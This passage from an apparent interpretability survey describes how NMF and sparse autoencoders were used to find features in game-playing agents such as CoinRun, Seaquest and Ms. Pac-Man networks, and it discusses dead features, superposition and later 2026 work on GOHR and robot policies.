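The CoinRun researchers used NMF to find 16 groups in their agent's third convolutional layer and labelled them by hand. The labels include "coin", "buzzsaw obstacle" and "top/right edge of screen", but four of the 16 name two things, such as "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". NMF worked better when they applied it to each activation's contribution to the predicted reward, which ignores responses that don't affect that prediction. With either method, most groups consisted almost entirely of one channel, which is good evidence that single channels in that layer can be interpreted on their own.

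NMF normally uses fewer groups than there are channels, so it can't undo superposition. In the Seaquest example, two groups reproduce the activations exactly, and the activations for an enemy submarine look like those for the player's submarine plus those for a fish.

### Sparse autoencoders on Ms. Pac-Man networks

A sparse autoencoder can look for more features than there are units. It is a second network that learns to reproduce a layer's activations $h$ by way of a much longer list $f$, of which only a few entries may be active at a time:

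$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_e(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to make $\hat h$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each column of $W_d$ is then the direction of one feature. In the Seaquest example, an autoencoder with three features and $k = 1$ could have a separate feature for each object, though it would still represent a submarine next to a fish as an enemy.

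DuPlessie, in *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness*, applied this to 24 networks trained on Ms. Pac-Man. Unlike the standard DQN, each network takes a single colour frame rather than a stack, so it can't detect motion, and has three convolutional layers, a pooling layer and two dense layers of 512 units. Each trained for 20,000 games, and their average scores ranged from 358 to 2,411 points.

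DuPlessie then let each network play another 20,000 games and trained an autoencoder on the activations of its last dense layer. The autoencoder expanded the 512 units to 2,048 features, with 50 active at a time. To vary the games, the emulator repeated the previous action 25% of the time instead of using the network's choice.

Across 2,500 test games, 70% to 85% of the features in each autoencoder were dead, meaning they never became active. In earlier work on language models, dead and almost dead features together made up 10% to 50%. Seventeen of the 24 autoencoders had fewer than 512 live features, so they found fewer than one feature per unit.

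DuPlessie inspected several features by hand and found most of those with a suitable activation frequency interpretable, but a large minority not. He describes two in detail:

- Feature 748 was active in 8% of frames, most strongly when the player was leaving the bottom right corner after picking up a power-up. Removing it raised the values of moving down and right, so the feature steers the player away from an area it has already cleared.
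- Feature 63 was active in 0.56% of frames, in two different situations. Usually the player was heading for the power-up in the top right corner, but sometimes it was chasing a ghost that it could eat.

DuPlessie counts feature 63 as a failure because the autoencoder was supposed to separate such cases. It had room to do so, since over a thousand features were unused, and he does not settle why it didn't. The live features are also active often. If 50 of the roughly 300 to 600 live features are active at a time, the average one is active in 8% to 16% of frames. DuPlessie considers features active in more than about 10% of frames unlikely to be interpretable.

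The networks that played best tended to have a moderate number of live features, and a quadratic curve relating that number to score explained 33% of the variation in scores ($p = 0.015$). DuPlessie suggests that this moderate number might be close to the true number of features the task needs. The idea is tentative because it is based on 24 networks, and the count also depends on how the autoencoder trains and on the choice of 50 active features.

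The paper assumes superposition in these networks without testing for it. It states that there is generally no reason for features to align with units, but every layer uses a ReLU, which Elhage and colleagues give as a reason for such alignment. Most of the networks had fewer live features than units, which doesn't rule out superposition but isn't evidence for it either. A direct test would have people rate the 512 units and the live features side by side, without knowing which is which.

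Later work has mostly moved to other kinds of agent. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies an agent for the Game of Hidden Rules that makes its decisions as a sequence of tokens, not a convolutional Q-network. Its autoencoder has to reconstruct the agent's preferences between actions as well as its activations:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert \hat h - h \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert f \rVert_1 + \alpha \lVert \hat \ell - \ell \rVert^2$$

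The second term replaces the fixed limit of 50 with a penalty on the features' total activity. In the third, $\ell$ is the agent's score for each action, $\hat\ell$ is a linear prediction of it from the features, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. For a DQN, the Q-values could replace $\ell$. This should favour features that affect play over those that only account for much of the activity, and might help with the ball, which is important but tiny.

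In research on robots that follow written instructions, *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) assumes that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns that an autoencoder may not separate these quantities perfectly.

An autoencoder also gives the analyst more candidates, which increases the chance of finding a match by luck. Its features need the same controls as single units, including a comparison with an autoencoder trained on the activations of an untrained network. The most useful comparison for a ball feature is with the best single unit in the same layer, with both scored on the same new games. If the unit does equally well, the autoencoder has added nothing for that object.
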